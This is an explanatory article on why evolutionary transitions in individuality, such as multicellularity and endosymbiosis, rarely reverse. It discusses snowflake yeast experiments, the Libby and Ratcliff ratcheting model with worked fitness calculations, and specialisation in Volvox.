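# Ratchets and entrenchment: why transitions in individuality are hard to reverse

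## What it means for a transition in individuality to be irreversible

An evolutionary transition in individuality is a change after which units that once reproduced independently reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Animals, for example, descend from single cells that each grew, divided and left descendants of their own. A skin cell still divides, but its line ends when the animal dies, and only eggs and sperm pass genes to the next generation. Mitochondria, the compartments that supply most of a cell's usable energy, descend from free-living bacteria and now multiply only within the cells that house them. Whole animals have also become parts of larger units. In many ant species, the workers dig, forage and nurse while a queen lays the eggs, so a worker passes on its genes almost entirely through the colony.

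In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, Szathmáry (2015) distinguishes two kinds of transition, using terms from the biologist David Queller. In a fraternal transition, units of the same kind stay together, as the cells of an animal do. In an egalitarian transition, units of different kinds combine, as a host cell and a bacterium did. The difference matters for reversal because, when the partners are of different kinds, one may be less able than the other to go back to living independently.

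### Contingent irreversibility

The modern discussion dates from 1995, when John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published a book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, and a short paper in *Nature*. They listed eight transitions, which they defined mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information. They also noticed that, in many of these transitions, entities that had been able to replicate alone could afterwards replicate only as part of something larger. Critics objected that the list mixed different kinds of transition. As *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts, the step from primate societies to human societies with language did not turn free-living organisms into parts of a new individual, and the field has since concentrated on transitions that did produce new individuals in this way.

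*Selfish rebels in a parliament of genes*, Mark Pagel's 1995 review of the book in Times Higher Education, picks out several processes that explain why larger units last. Most multicellular bodies grow from one cell, so their cells share nearly all their genes and have little to gain by competing. Suppressors elsewhere in the genome act against a gene that promotes itself at the body's expense. The book's term for this is central control. An entity that has replicated inside a larger whole for long enough may also lose the ability to replicate outside it, which is called contingent irreversibility. Mitochondria are the standard example. They would die outside the cell, if only because many of their genes are now in the nucleus.

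The irreversibility is contingent because whatever traps the part is an accident of later history, and need not be related to the benefit that brought the group together. Natural selection cannot have favoured the first partnership on the grounds that it would later be hard to leave. Explaining why groups form therefore does not explain why they persist, and evidence for one explanation is not automatically evidence for the other.

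### When the definition settles the question

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, made the observation part of their definition of a major transition, which has two conditions. The members must depend on one another, so that none can replicate except as part of the group, and conflict among them must be so slight that the group acts as a single organism. Their classification of cases shows that either condition can hold without the other.

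| Group | Do members need the group to reproduce? | Is conflict negligible? | Completed transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, plants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Social aphids | No | Yes | No |
| *Melipona* bees | Yes | No | No |
| Dictyostelid slime moulds | No | No | No |
| Human societies | No | No | No |

A social aphid queen can still breed if her soldiers disappear. *Melipona* bees cannot manage without the colony, but between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, which is wasteful for the colony. Slime mould cells can live as separate amoebae for many generations and gather into a fruiting body only when conditions turn harsh.

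West and colleagues treat "mutual dependence" and "contingent irreversibility" as two names for the first condition. But if biologists count a change as a transition only when the parts can no longer live alone, the claim that transitions in individuality are irreversible risks being true by definition. A lineage that formed groups and later dissolved them would not count as having made a transition, so no observation could count against the claim.

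The problem eases because West and colleagues' condition concerns only whether breaking up the group would stop its present members replicating, not what their descendants might evolve. West and colleagues acknowledge that evolution has sometimes undone mutual dependence: some parasites of humans have lost their mitochondria, and several lineages have lost their plastids, the compartments in which plants and algae photosynthesise. In these cases, though, it was the host that became independent, and no mitochondrion went back to living as a bacterium.

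The claim that a transition is irreversible is informative if it concerns how often dependent lineages regain independence, measured separately from how dependent they are. A census of living species that still form integrated groups undercounts reversals, because it leaves out any lineage that became dependent and then reverted, unless a family tree reveals its past. West and colleagues reported an almost complete lack of research on why members of groups lose the traits they would need to reproduce alone.

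### Four things that might go back

Some of the disagreement about reversal comes from treating four different events as one.

Tumour cells escape the body's limits on growth, but their descendants ordinarily die with the patient. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry remarked that cancer cells have no future as protists, the mostly single-celled organisms that include amoebae. A few cancers outlive their first host by spreading from animal to animal, among dogs and among Tasmanian devils, but they live as parasites. Quanta Magazine (2019) reported that researchers were examining whether the myxosporeans, a group of more than 2,000 species of microscopic parasites, might be the first known animals to have begun as a cancer. Even if they did, the escaped cells would still have come to depend on other animals, since myxosporeans live in the bodies of fish and worms.

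A lineage reverts to single-celled life, in the proper sense, when the descendants of a group live and reproduce as separate cells, generation after generation. *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* (Libby, Conlin and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Mutations in a small number of genes make its cells produce a glue that holds them in a mat, and further mutations frequently turn the mat-formers back into loose cells. A slime mould amoeba that hatches from a spore has not reverted in this sense, because its genome supports both ways of living and its life cycle alternates between them.

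Reversion can involve the return of old genes or the reactivation of silent ones, but it requires neither, because a new mutation elsewhere can also free cells from multicellular control. Cancer research offers an example of how easily people confuse reversion with the revival of old genes. Some theorists hold that a tumour is an atavism, a relapse into a genetic programme inherited from single-celled ancestors. Daignan-Fornier and Pradeu (2024), in *Critically assessing atavism, an evolution-centered and deterministic hypothesis on cancer*, examine that hypothesis as a claim beyond the more common view that mutations let cells multiply and invade. Such mutations could free a cell from multicellular control without reviving any ancestral programme.

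How likely lost genes are to return depends on how they were lost. *Multidomain ribosomal protein trees and the planctobacterial origin of neomura (eukaryotes, archaebacteria)* contrasts changes to a single letter of DNA, which reverse easily, with large numbers of duplications and deletions, which are practically permanent. The argument that reversal is improbable is strong for a whole genome but weak for a lineage whose group life depends on one or two small mutations.

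Finally, a lineage may regain an old function in a new way. House dust mites live freely in people's homes, but their family tree indicates that they descend from permanent parasites of warm-blooded animals. Parasitism is not a transition in individuality, since parasite and host never came to reproduce as one unit. Still, the mites suggest that a lineage can become independent again after long dependence, without regaining the body of its free-living ancestor.

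"Irreversible" and "ratchet" also have other meanings in biology, which causes confusion. Developmental biologists call a body cell's specialisation irreversible when the cell can no longer produce reproductive cells within the same organism's lifetime. *Evolution of irreversible somatic differentiation*, a modelling study, found that such one-way development evolves only where switching cell types puts the organism at a disadvantage. This irreversibility applies within a single life cycle, so a species with such cells could still evolve back to single-celled life over many generations. Muller's ratchet is the build-up of harmful mutations in populations that do not recombine their genes.

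### Dollo's law and one-way evolution

The oldest general statement about reversal comes from the palaeontologist Louis Dollo, who wrote in 1893 that "an organism never returns exactly to a former state", even in the conditions its ancestors lived in, and that it always keeps some trace of the intermediate stages. *Challenging and redefining Dollo’s law of evolution* attributes the current, stronger version, that evolution does not reverse and lost structures cannot reappear, to the later palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson. Richard Dawkins interprets the law as a claim about probability, that evolution is unlikely to follow any long path through many genetic changes twice, in either direction.

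Dollo's law, as he worded it, allows far more than its reputation suggests. A multicellular alga whose descendants became single cells again, with altered genes left over from group life, would obey it. The law therefore cannot explain why the parts of animals don't return to living independently. Only Simpson's version forbids the return of a lost structure, and it has apparent counterexamples. National Geographic's *Recoil from Dollo's Law* reports one from Rachel Collin and Roberto Cipriani, who used three genes from 94 species to build a family tree of slipper limpets and their relatives. Only about a dozen of the group's 200 species have coiled shells, and on this tree coiling returned at least twice, after an absence estimated from fossils at 20 to 100 million years.

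Such trees need careful interpretation. Goldberg and Igić (2008), in *On Phylogenetic Tests of Irreversible Evolution*, simulated a trait that lineages could lose but never regain, and found that the usual statistical tests often gave false evidence of a regain. Some errors came from wrong assumptions about the state of the earliest ancestor, and others from ignoring the trait's effect on how fast species multiply and die out. If species without the trait split into new species faster, the few that kept it end up scattered among many that lost it, which looks as if the trait evolved again several times. That possibility would need to be ruled out before treating a dozen coiled species among 200 as evidence that coiling was regained, and likewise for any tree that appears to show groups turning back into single cells.

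*On irreversible evolution* (Bull and Charnov, 1985) deals with particular evolutionary paths that seem to run in one direction only. A standard example is the move to self-fertilisation in plants. Many plants have a mechanism for rejecting their own pollen. Biologists at UC San Diego found that this mechanism is very old, that lineages have often lost it, and that none had regained it. One reason may be that selfing becomes less harmful once it is established. Inbreeding exposes hidden harmful mutations and selection removes them, so the plant has less to gain from a partner's pollen. The San Diego biologists also asked why so many species still have the mechanism if its loss is frequent and permanent. They inferred that it must give some advantage to the lineages that keep it.

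For any one-way change, we can ask whether the variants that would reverse it have stopped arising, or whether they still arise but lose to their competitors. This framing is more useful than a general law. We need different evidence to test each possibility, and we can infer little about one kind of barrier from the presence of the other.

### Snowflake yeast

Experiments on laboratory yeast have done the most to make these questions testable. Baker's yeast reproduces by budding, and the daughter cell normally separates from its mother. In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues reported growing yeast in a rich liquid and repeatedly starting the next culture from only the bottom fraction, which selected for fast sinking. *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model* describes how branching, snowflake-shaped clusters took over after a few transfers. The clusters reproduced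 by shedding smaller multicellular pieces and did not fall apart into single cells.

Libby and colleagues note that two independent sets of experiments traced such clustering to the loss of one gene, *ACE2*, without which daughter cells stay attached. Every cell in a new snowflake normally descends from one founder, so the cluster is clonal, unlike the aggregative groups that slime moulds form when separate cells come together.

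This yeast illustrates three terms from genetics. Fitness is the number of surviving descendants that a cell or organism can expect, compared with its competitors, in a given environment. Snowflake yeast had about 10 per cent lower fitness than its single-celled ancestor when sinking gave no advantage, probably because nutrients reach the inner cells slowly. Losing *ACE2* therefore helps in one environment and harms in another, which is an example of pleiotropy, where a single mutation has multiple effects. Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. For example, repairing *ACE2* in a newly formed snowflake should release cells much like the ancestor, but after thousands of generations in clusters, the same repair might release cells with many changes that make them poorly suited to living alone.

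Newly evolved snowflake yeast has not completed a transition by West and colleagues' test, because a cell freed from the cluster can still grow and divide. The fact that it reverts easily is therefore weak evidence about animals, whose cells have had hundreds of millions of years to become dependent on one another. Snowflake yeast is useful because researchers can watch a barrier to reversion form, if one does.

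### Five explanations

There are five competing accounts of why parts rarely return to independent life. Libby and colleagues argue that adaptation to the group acts as a ratchet, making independent cells either less fit or less likely to arise. In accounts based on specialisation, parts that divide the work lose the functions they no longer use, until none can survive alone. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* summarises Jacobus Boomsma's framework, which places irreversible commitment at the origin of a transition, as when ant workers first become a permanent caste. Constructive neutral evolution is the proposal that parts can come to depend on one another through changes that gave no advantage when they arose. In the fifth account, reversal often stays possible, and groups persist mainly because group life remains advantageous.

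## Adaptation to group life as a ratchet

Eric Libby, a mathematical biologist, and William Ratcliff, who had led the first snowflake yeast experiments, published "Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity" in *Science* in 2014. They proposed that cells in clusters acquire traits that entrench them in group life, and that these traits stabilise the group long enough for more complex bodies to evolve.

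The proposal starts from the observation that cells form groups easily but also do very well alone. In NASA's *How Did Multicellular Life Evolve?* (2017), Libby points out that single-celled organisms are much more abundant than multicellular ones and have existed for at least 2 billion years longer. He adds that the first multicellular organisms were only a mutation away from being single-celled again. Mats of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* show how a group can break down. Cells in a mat get more oxygen, but mutants that make no glue benefit from the mat without helping to hold it together. According to the Santa Fe Institute, where Libby worked, these mutants also tend to escape when the mat collapses.

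Ratcheting is a way for groups to survive such pressure. Suppose a mutation helps a cell in a cluster but would harm the same cell if it lived alone. As long as every cell lives in a cluster, natural selection favours the mutation and it spreads, because no cell is exposed to the harm. If a later mutation releases a cell from the cluster, that cell still carries the earlier mutation and competes badly on its own. Further mutations of the same kind add to this disadvantage. Ratcheting therefore offers a mechanism for contingent irreversibility.

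Ratcheting can also occur in small groups whose cells do not divide labour and that have no means of suppressing cheats. Libby and colleagues suggest that ratcheting traits could be common early in a transition, since a trait only has to help in the group and be a disadvantage outside it. A cell in a cluster has different neighbours, less room and less food than a cell on its own, so the best traits for the two settings could differ in many ways. The volvocine green algae, whose living species range from single cells to large spherical colonies, may be an example. If the best number of successive cell divisions differs between a small colony and a solitary cell, adapting to one way of life makes the alga less suited to the other.

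The traits in this proposal harm cells that live alone, so they do not restrain a cancer cell, which stays in the body and multiplies at its expense. The control of conflict inside groups therefore needs a separate explanation, such as growth from a single founding cell.

### Group cells and independent cells

In 2016 Libby and Ratcliff, with Peter Conlin and Ben Kerr, turned the proposal into a mathematical model of a population of independent cells (I) and group cells (G). The fitness of the G cells includes whatever a cell gains or loses by belonging to a group, and the model contains no actual groups.

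The environment has two states, E_G and E_I. Group (G) cells do better in E_G, and independent (I) cells do better in E_I. A cell's chance of being the next to divide is proportional to its fitness. For example, if one I cell with a fitness of 1 competes with two G cells with a fitness of 0.9 each, the I cell has a 1 in 2.8 chance, or about 36 per cent, of dividing next.

Each round begins with 100 cells, which multiply until there are 100,000. The simulation then picks 100 of them at random to start the next round. At every division, a cell has a 1 in 1,000 chance of gaining a beneficial mutation. It may also switch type, with the same probability from G to I as from I to G. Libby and colleagues leave out harmful mutations for simplicity.

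The size of a beneficial mutation, Δs, is random, with an average of 1/35 (just under 3 per cent), and small mutations are more common than large ones. A cell gets the full benefit in the environment that suits its type and a fifth of the benefit in the other. The disadvantage of being the wrong type for the environment is c. Libby and colleagues compare two versions of the model, which differ only in how a mutation affects the opposite type. Without ratcheting, a mutation that improves a group cell has no effect on the independent cells that descend from it. With ratcheting, it lowers their fitness by Δs in both environments.

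| Cell | Fitness in E_G (favours groups) | Fitness in E_I (favours single cells) |
|---|---|---|
| Group cell at the start | 1 | 1 − c |
| Independent cell at the start | 1 − c | 1 |
| Group cell after one beneficial mutation | 1 + Δs | 1 − c + Δs/5 |
| Its independent descendant, without ratcheting | 1 − c | 1 |
| Its independent descendant, with ratcheting | 1 − c − Δs | 1 − Δs |

Selection favors reversion in E_I, so the gap between the two types in that environment determines how quickly independent cells take over. At the start, independent cells lead by 1 − (1 − c), which is c. After one group-adapted mutation without ratcheting, they lead by 1 − (1 − c + 0.2Δs), or c − 0.2Δs. With ratcheting, they lead by (1 − Δs) − (1 − c + 0.2Δs), or c − 1.2Δs. The same mutation therefore narrows the gap six times as much when it also harms independent cells. In E_G, ratcheting increases the group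 cells' lead from c to c + 2Δs instead of c + Δs, so they drive out independent cells sooner.

### How many mutations it takes

These expressions give a rough idea of how much adaptation would remove the advantage of reverting. The figures below are calculated from the fitness table, not taken from the simulations. Each is c divided by the effect of an average mutation, assuming that the effects of successive mutations add.

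| Starting advantage of single cells in E_I | Average mutations needed with ratcheting | Average mutations needed without ratcheting |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0.1 | about 3 | about 18 |
| c = 0.5 | about 15 | about 88 |

The true numbers would be somewhat lower, because larger mutations are more likely to spread than small ones.

Ratcheting can matter even if it only narrows the gap. Suppose that single cells make up 1 per cent of the population when the environment starts to favour them, that c is 0.1, and that no more cells switch type. Single cells would then need roughly 13 rounds to reach 99 per cent. One average ratcheting mutation in the group cells raises that to about 20 rounds, and two raise it to about 40. This delay may let the groups last until conditions favour them again, which is what Libby and colleagues mean by saying that ratcheting stabilises group life.

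Libby and colleagues simulated populations that spent varying lengths of time in E_G before the environment changed to E_I, then counted the rounds until independent cells made up 99 per cent of the population. With ratcheting and a starting gap of 0.1, group cells lasted longer the more time they had spent in E_G. Without ratcheting, extra time in E_G had only a small effect, which came from clearing out independent cells that were already present. Depending on which mutations happened to spread, group cells in some runs persisted three to five times as long as in the median run. In an extreme case, where the fitness of independent cells in E_I fell below that of group cells, some populations still contained group cells when the simulation stopped at 300 rounds.

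When Libby and colleagues raised c to 0.5, ratcheting made no visible difference because three average mutations, enough to remove a gap of 0.1, only reduce a gap of 0.5 to about 0.4. Single cells with a lead that size still take over quickly. One large mutation is also very unlikely to close the gap, since only 1 mutation in 40 million is larger than 0.5 under the model's distribution, compared with about 1 in 33 larger than 0.1.

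The bottleneck also keeps mutations scarce. About 100 beneficial mutations arise in each round, but most appear late, when the population is large, and only 1 cell in 1,000 survives to the next round. A rough calculation that ignores selection suggests that, on average, fewer than one new mutant cell per round survives the bottleneck. Libby and colleagues therefore expect ratcheting to work better with a larger population or a wider bottleneck.

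The result at c = 0.5 is therefore weak evidence about what could happen over millions of years in populations far larger than 100,000, but it does show that ratcheting is easiest where group life has only a small initial disadvantage. The 10 per cent disadvantage measured in early snowflake yeast is at the favourable end of this range. If the initial disadvantage were large, the environment would have to favour groups for much longer before a lineage had any protection against reversion.

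### Making revertants rarer

So far, the probability of switching has stayed fixed, and only the success of the revertants has changed. Libby and colleagues call this type 1 ratcheting. In type 2 ratcheting, mutation produces revertants less often. A lineage might lose a gene that single-celled life requires, or its genome might change so that freeing a cell takes several mutations instead of one. Such a change could be a side effect of a mutation that helps the group, or it could spread because selection favours less switching.

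Selection could favour less switching in E_G. If each group cell divides once per time step and its new cell is independent with probability p, the number of group cells multiplies by 2 − p at each step. In the most extreme case that Libby and colleagues consider, independent cells leave no descendants, and the total population after t steps is 2(2 − p)^(t − 1) times the starting number. After ten steps, the population is about 63 per cent of the size it would have reached without switching if p is 0.1, and 99.6 per cent if p is 0.001. Reducing p always increases population growth in this environment, but nearly all of the gain comes from the early reductions.

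The full simulation followed this pattern. During prolonged growth in E_G, the switching probability evolved from 0.1 towards 0.001, whether c was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9. It did not fall much further because the remaining benefit was too small to matter in a population of 100,000.

The starting value of 0.1 limits what this shows. Switching at one division in ten is typical of a genetic switch that flips back and forth, and ordinary mutation in a single gene is far rarer than even 0.001. Selection for less switching would therefore be weak in a lineage that reverts by ordinary mutation, and type 2 ratcheting would more plausibly arise there as a side effect of other changes than through direct selection on the switching rate.

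Type 1 mutations can easily close a small gap between the cell types, whereas a large gap favours type 2 ratcheting because each switch to the wrong type does more harm. But either kind of ratcheting can also make the other more likely.

Libby and colleagues show this with an environment that alternates between E_G and E_I every ten generations. If both types suffer equally in the wrong environment, with c at 0.1 for each, a lineage grows fastest by switching often, with a probability of about 0.2, because it then always has some cells suited to the conditions. If type 1 mutations reduce the single cells' advantage in E_I to 0.07 while the group cells' advantage in E_G stays at 0.1, the best switching probability falls below one in a million. By the earlier arithmetic, an average ratcheting mutation would reduce the single cells' advantage to about 0.066, so one could be enough to make selection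 act against frequent switching.

Type 2 ratcheting helps type 1 more modestly. When fewer divisions produce independent cells, more group cells divide, so a group-adapted mutation has more chances to arise. If n is the number of divisions, m is the mutation rate and λ is 35, the chance of finding at least one mutation large enough to close a gap of c is 1 − (1 − e^(−λc))^(nm). Compared with a population in which every division switches type, less switching raises this chance by a factor of up to 2.4 when c is 0.5, and up to 3 when c is 0.75. Even against that extreme baseline, the gain is small because the mutations are so rare.

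### Raised cell death in yeast clusters

The model applies to living cells only if some traits are useful in a group but harm cells outside it. The leading candidate comes from snowflake yeast. *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues, 2012) reports that after clusters had taken over all ten experimental populations, the cells began to die more often by apoptosis, an orderly form of cell self-destruction. Apoptosis only harms a yeast cell living alone, but it may be useful in a cluster, because a dead cell is a weak link where a branch can break off and start a new cluster.

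Several results support that interpretation. In the earliest clusters, sampled after 14 to 28 daily transfers, the frequency of dying cells was unrelated to how fast the clusters sank. By 60 transfers the two were closely correlated (r² = 0.91), although this comparison used isolates from only five populations. Meanwhile, offspring clusters had shrunk from 40 per cent of their parent's size to less than 20 per cent. Among offspring clusters containing dead cells, the cell at the point of separation was dead in 76 per cent of cases, against 6 per cent expected by chance. Breaking clusters apart by hand did not kill cells, which suggests that cell death causes the separation rather than resulting from it. When the researchers used acetate to raise the share of dying cells in an early isolate from 0.2 to 2.7 per cent, its offspring also became proportionally smaller.

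Large clusters sink faster, so it is less obvious why selection for fast sinking would favour smaller offspring. Libby, Ratcliff and colleagues (2014), in *Geometry Shapes Evolution of Early Multicellularity*, trace the benefit to the branching shape of the cluster, whose centre soon fills up. In a model where every cell divides each generation, parts of the interior run out of room in the twelfth generation. The cells there cannot move outwards because they are attached to their neighbours. When a cell dies and a link breaks, cells that had stopped dividing can start again. Over 21 generations, simulated clusters with limits on space and on attachments per cell ended with more living cells when the death rate was higher.

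Increased cell death did not help when selection required clusters close to the largest possible size, and it would probably help less where food is scarce and no new cell can replace the dead one. Within those limits, the geometric model explains how a trait that kills the cells expressing it could spread through a population of clusters. The same paper argues that increased cell death also works as a ratchet, since a cell that left its cluster with this trait would compete poorly with cells that had never formed groups.

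Salva Duran-Nebreda and Ricard Solé proposed a rival explanation in 2015, that waste products accumulate in large clusters and poison the cells inside. If so, cells released from a cluster would recover, and raised cell death would not hinder single-celled life. Pentz, Taylor and Ratcliff (2015), in *Apoptosis in snowflake yeast*, tested this by giving snowflake yeast a working copy of the ancestral *ACE2* gene, which returned it to single cells. These cells died at a rate similar to that of the clusters they came from, even though they were no longer crowded. The researchers also found that larger clusters contain a greater share of old cells, which may explain why, within a strain, larger clusters have more cell death.

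This experiment is important evidence for ratcheting because it shows that revertants keep a trait that evolved in clusters, but it does not measure how much, if at all, the trait harms them. Libby and colleagues call raised cell death "presumably maladaptive" for single cells, and they recommend competitions in which researchers add or remove a candidate trait in both the single-cell and group settings. The size of any such effect also matters, because if raised cell death harms single cells only slightly, it would meet the definition of a ratcheting trait but do little to prevent reversion.

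There is also some evidence that group-adapted mutations more generally harm single cells. Pentz (2019), in *Exploring the Ecological and Evolutionary Consequences of Clonal and Aggregative Development*, selected for large clusters over 24 weeks in two kinds of yeast engineered from the same single-celled ancestor: clonal snowflake yeast and aggregative "floc" yeast. The evolved snowflake populations carried a larger proportion of mutations that reduce single-cell growth than the floc populations did. Pentz suggests that these mutations may benefit the cluster, which they must do to count as ratcheting mutations, but for many of them that benefit is still a hypothesis.

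### The assumptions behind the ratchet

The model's main result follows closely from the assumption, in one line of the fitness table, that a ratcheting mutation harms single cells exactly as much as it helps group cells. This harm accounts for Δs of the 1.2Δs by which each such mutation narrows the gap. Closing a gap of 0.1 would take about 5 average mutations if the harm were half the benefit and about 12 if it were a tenth, compared with 18 without any ratcheting. The model works out the consequences of a trade-off between group and solitary life but does not explain why the trade-off exists. Libby and colleagues acknowledge that they give no mechanism for why selection would favour such traits, and say that only more data can settle how common ratcheting mutations are.

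The assumption also applies in both directions. When an independent cell gains a beneficial mutation in E_I, the ratcheting version of the model reduces the fitness of its group-forming descendants by the same amount. A population that spends a long time as single cells therefore becomes less suited to group life. The direction of ratcheting depends on how long a population spends in each environment, and the model contains no general tendency towards groups.

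The model contains no groups, so it also leaves out differences in how groups form and hold together. *P. fluorescens* mats are flexible and regularly release single cells, while Libby and colleagues expect physical barriers or a reproductive division of labour to make leaving harder. How a group forms also affects which mutations can spread. According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, a new mutation in clonal snowflake yeast ends up in entire clusters, where selection can act on its effect on the group. In an aggregative group, a mutation that slows its own cell's growth for the good of the group also benefits cells that lack it. Ratcheting mutations should therefore accumulate more easily in clonal groups, which fits Pentz's comparison.

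Finally, the model applies only to lineages that can do without a free-living single-celled stage. The multicellular stage of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* helps it reach places with more food, but only the amoebae that hatch from its spores can colonise them. The species therefore benefits from forming groups only once it returns to single-celled life. A mutation that harmed the amoebae would do so in every cycle, so selection would tend to remove it. Libby and colleagues conclude that ratcheting into either form would be detrimental to such species. This could help explain why slime moulds have kept both ways of living, whereas snowflake yeast can accumulate traits that would handicap a solitary cell. Animals also begin life as single cells, but an egg does not feed and multiply on its own as an amoeba does, so there is much less opportunity for selection to preserve the traits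 of independent life.

### Ratcheting as the breaking of a trade-off

Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, describe ratcheting as one case of a wider process. A trade-off here is a constraint that prevents an organism from doing well at two things at once. Cyanobacteria, for example, can both photosynthesise and turn nitrogen from the air into a usable form, but the oxygen from photosynthesis disables the enzyme that captures nitrogen. Some single-celled species photosynthesise by day and capture nitrogen at night. The filamentous *Anabaena* has separate cells for capturing nitrogen, and does well at both. Bourrat and colleagues propose that groups often form while such a trade-off still holds, and that rare mutations later let them escape it. These mutations, which would not have broken the trade-off in a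 single-celled ancestor, make group life more likely to last.

Bourrat and colleagues also clarify what it means to say that group life lowers the fitness of cells. They prove that, once the mix of group sizes is stable, cells and groups increase at the same long-term rate, provided that researchers measure both over the same period and the same events. Biologists had often described a transition instead as a transfer of fitness from cells to groups, because groups seemed to reproduce better while their cells grew more slowly. Group life can, however, lower the fitness that a cell would have if it lived alone. Type 1 ratcheting concerns this hypothetical fitness, which affects evolution only when revertants appear.

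Cells can adapt to group life without becoming less fit on their own, so good adaptation to the group is not enough to show that reversal has become harder. Elongated cells pack better in a snowflake cluster, but round cells do better alone. Selection for elongated cells in clusters would therefore make revertants, the cells that return to living alone, less fit. Bourrat and colleagues point out that if elongated cells also did better alone, evolution within clusters would take the same course and the cells would become just as well adapted to the group, but no ratchet would form.

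When Bourrat and colleagues translated the 2016 model into their own terms, reversal became easier before it became harder. Their simulated population alternates between E_G and E_I and starts with equal costs for the two types and a switching probability of 1 in 100,000. Mutations that change the switching rate are common and type 1 mutations are rare, although Bourrat and colleagues describe type 2 as the rarer kind in one summary sentence. The switching probability first rises to 0.2, because lineages that produce both types do better in a changing environment. Type 1 mutations then slowly accumulate and shift the population towards group cells. The switching probability falls again only after this shift begins, and the proportion of group cells continues to grow.

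In this version, Bourrat and colleagues hold the fitness of single cells in E_I at 1 and let group cells catch up, whereas in the original 2016 fitness table the gap narrows mostly because revertants lose fitness. The two versions give the same result when group cells compete with their own revertants, but not when they compete with single cells whose ancestors never lived in groups. With c at 0.1, three average ratcheting mutations give group cells a fitness of about 0.917 in E_I and their revertants about 0.914, so reverting no longer gives an advantage, but a single cell from a lineage that never formed groups would still have a fitness of 1.

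In the yeast experiment, clusters drove their single-celled ancestors extinct in all ten populations within 60 days, so no outside single-celled competitors remained. In nature, other single-celled lineages are usually present. If the environment favored single cells for long enough, a group lineage that had only made its own revertants less fit would probably lose to these competitors and die out without ever returning to single-celled life.

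## Specialisation and lost functions

In the ratcheting model, a cell that leaves its group can still feed, grow and divide, although it may lose to its competitors. Specialisation can make reversal harder, because a cell that relies on its partners for an essential function cannot survive alone, even without competitors. West and colleagues attribute most cases of mutual dependence to extreme division of labour. In the higher termites, for example, queens can no longer feed and rear their young, and workers can no longer reproduce.

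### From shared work to missing genes

Division of labour tends to evolve when two tasks compete for the same time and energy and the returns on each accelerate, so that doubling the effort on a task more than doubles the result. A calculation shows how this can benefit a group while leaving its members helpless alone. The simplest models treat fitness as survival multiplied by reproduction (Grochau-Wright, Nedelcu and Michod, 2023, *The Genetics of Fitness Reorganization during the Transition to Multicellularity*). Suppose two cells pool their survival and reproduction, each cell has one unit of effort, and an effort of x yields a return of x^a. Generalists split their effort equally between the tasks, while specialists take one task each.

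| Returns on effort | Two generalists together | Two specialists together | One generalist alone | One specialist alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (a = 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Proportional (a = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Accelerating (a = 2) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 |

With accelerating returns, a pair of specialists is four times as fit as a pair of generalists. A specialist alone has a fitness of zero because it performs only one of the two tasks.

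A specialist that still has all its genes could resume the other task, so its dependence is not yet permanent. Dependence becomes harder to undo when genes decay. In a population of solitary cells, selection removes mutations that disable an essential gene, because the cells that carry them die. If a partner supplies the function, those cells survive and the disabled gene can spread. It spreads faster if the function uses a lot of energy or materials, because cells without it save those resources.

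A disabled gene can also spread by genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies, which is strongest in small populations. West and colleagues point out that drift can inactivate and eventually delete mildly useful genes in symbionts, organisms that live in close association with a host. The host may then evolve to perform the lost functions. Hosts lose functions too. Some corals no longer make the amino acid cysteine and get it from their symbionts, and some oligochaete worms can no longer excrete their own waste. If drift alone removes a gene, the resulting dependence is an example of constructive neutral evolution.

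Such a loss can trap a whole lineage or only a single cell, depending on what happened to the gene. A human skin cell makes no haemoglobin, but it carries silent copies of the haemoglobin genes, and eggs and sperm pass working copies to the next generation. Switching a silent gene back on can restore its function. If a gene has disappeared from every cell in the lineage, the lineage can regain the function only by evolving a substitute or acquiring the gene from another organism.

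Division of labour tends to silence genes in fraternal groups, such as the cells of an animal, but can delete them in egalitarian groups, such as a host and the bacteria living inside it. An animal's cells share one genome, so a gene that is silent in some cells is usually active in others, where selection maintains it. A bacterium inside a host has its own genome, and if the host makes one of its genes unnecessary, selection no longer preserves that gene. A clonal lineage may still lose genes that served only solitary life, since no cell in the group uses them.

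### Germ and body cells in *Volvox*

The volvocine algae include single-celled *Chlamydomonas* as well as *Volvox*, so biologists can compare a specialised body cell with a close relative that lives alone. A colony of *Volvox carteri* contains about 2,000 small body cells and up to 16 large germ cells. The body cells beat whip-like strands called flagella to keep the colony at a suitable depth for light, and only the germ cells reproduce.

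The division of labour avoids a mechanical conflict between swimming and cell division. The structures that anchor a cell's flagella also help it to divide, and the rigid cell wall stops them from doing both at once. A dividing cell therefore swims poorly, and a large colony needs many rounds of division to produce offspring. If some cells never divide, the colony can keep swimming while the others divide.

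Each colony grows from a single germ cell. In the sixth round of division, 16 of the embryo's 32 cells divide unequally, and their larger daughters become the next germ cells. Cells smaller than 8 micrometres across after division switch on a gene called *regA*, which suppresses reproduction. Stark, Kirk and Schmitt (2001), in *Two enhancers and one silencer located in the introns of regA*, found three stretches of DNA within the gene that control it. Body cells need two of them to switch the gene on, and the third keeps it off in germ cells.

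Body cells keep some of the functions that growth requires. Grochau-Wright and colleagues report that photosynthesis genes are highly active in body cells, at about half the level in germ cells, although biologists had long supposed that *regA* acts by blocking photosynthesis. Germ cells seem to put the products of photosynthesis into starch, fats and amino acids for growth, while body cells break down starch and fats to make the material that surrounds the colony's cells.

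Mutants show that the sterile body cells of *Volvox* retain the ability to reproduce, which the gene *regA* suppresses. When a single mutation disables *regA*, the small cells first develop normally, then lose their flagella and become reproductive. Nedelcu and Michod (2006), in *The Evolutionary Origin of an Altruistic Gene*, report that such mutants arise spontaneously at a fairly high rate but have not established populations in nature, probably because their colonies lose the ability to swim. The mutation does not produce a single-celled alga, because a *Volvox* germ cell divides to form another colony.

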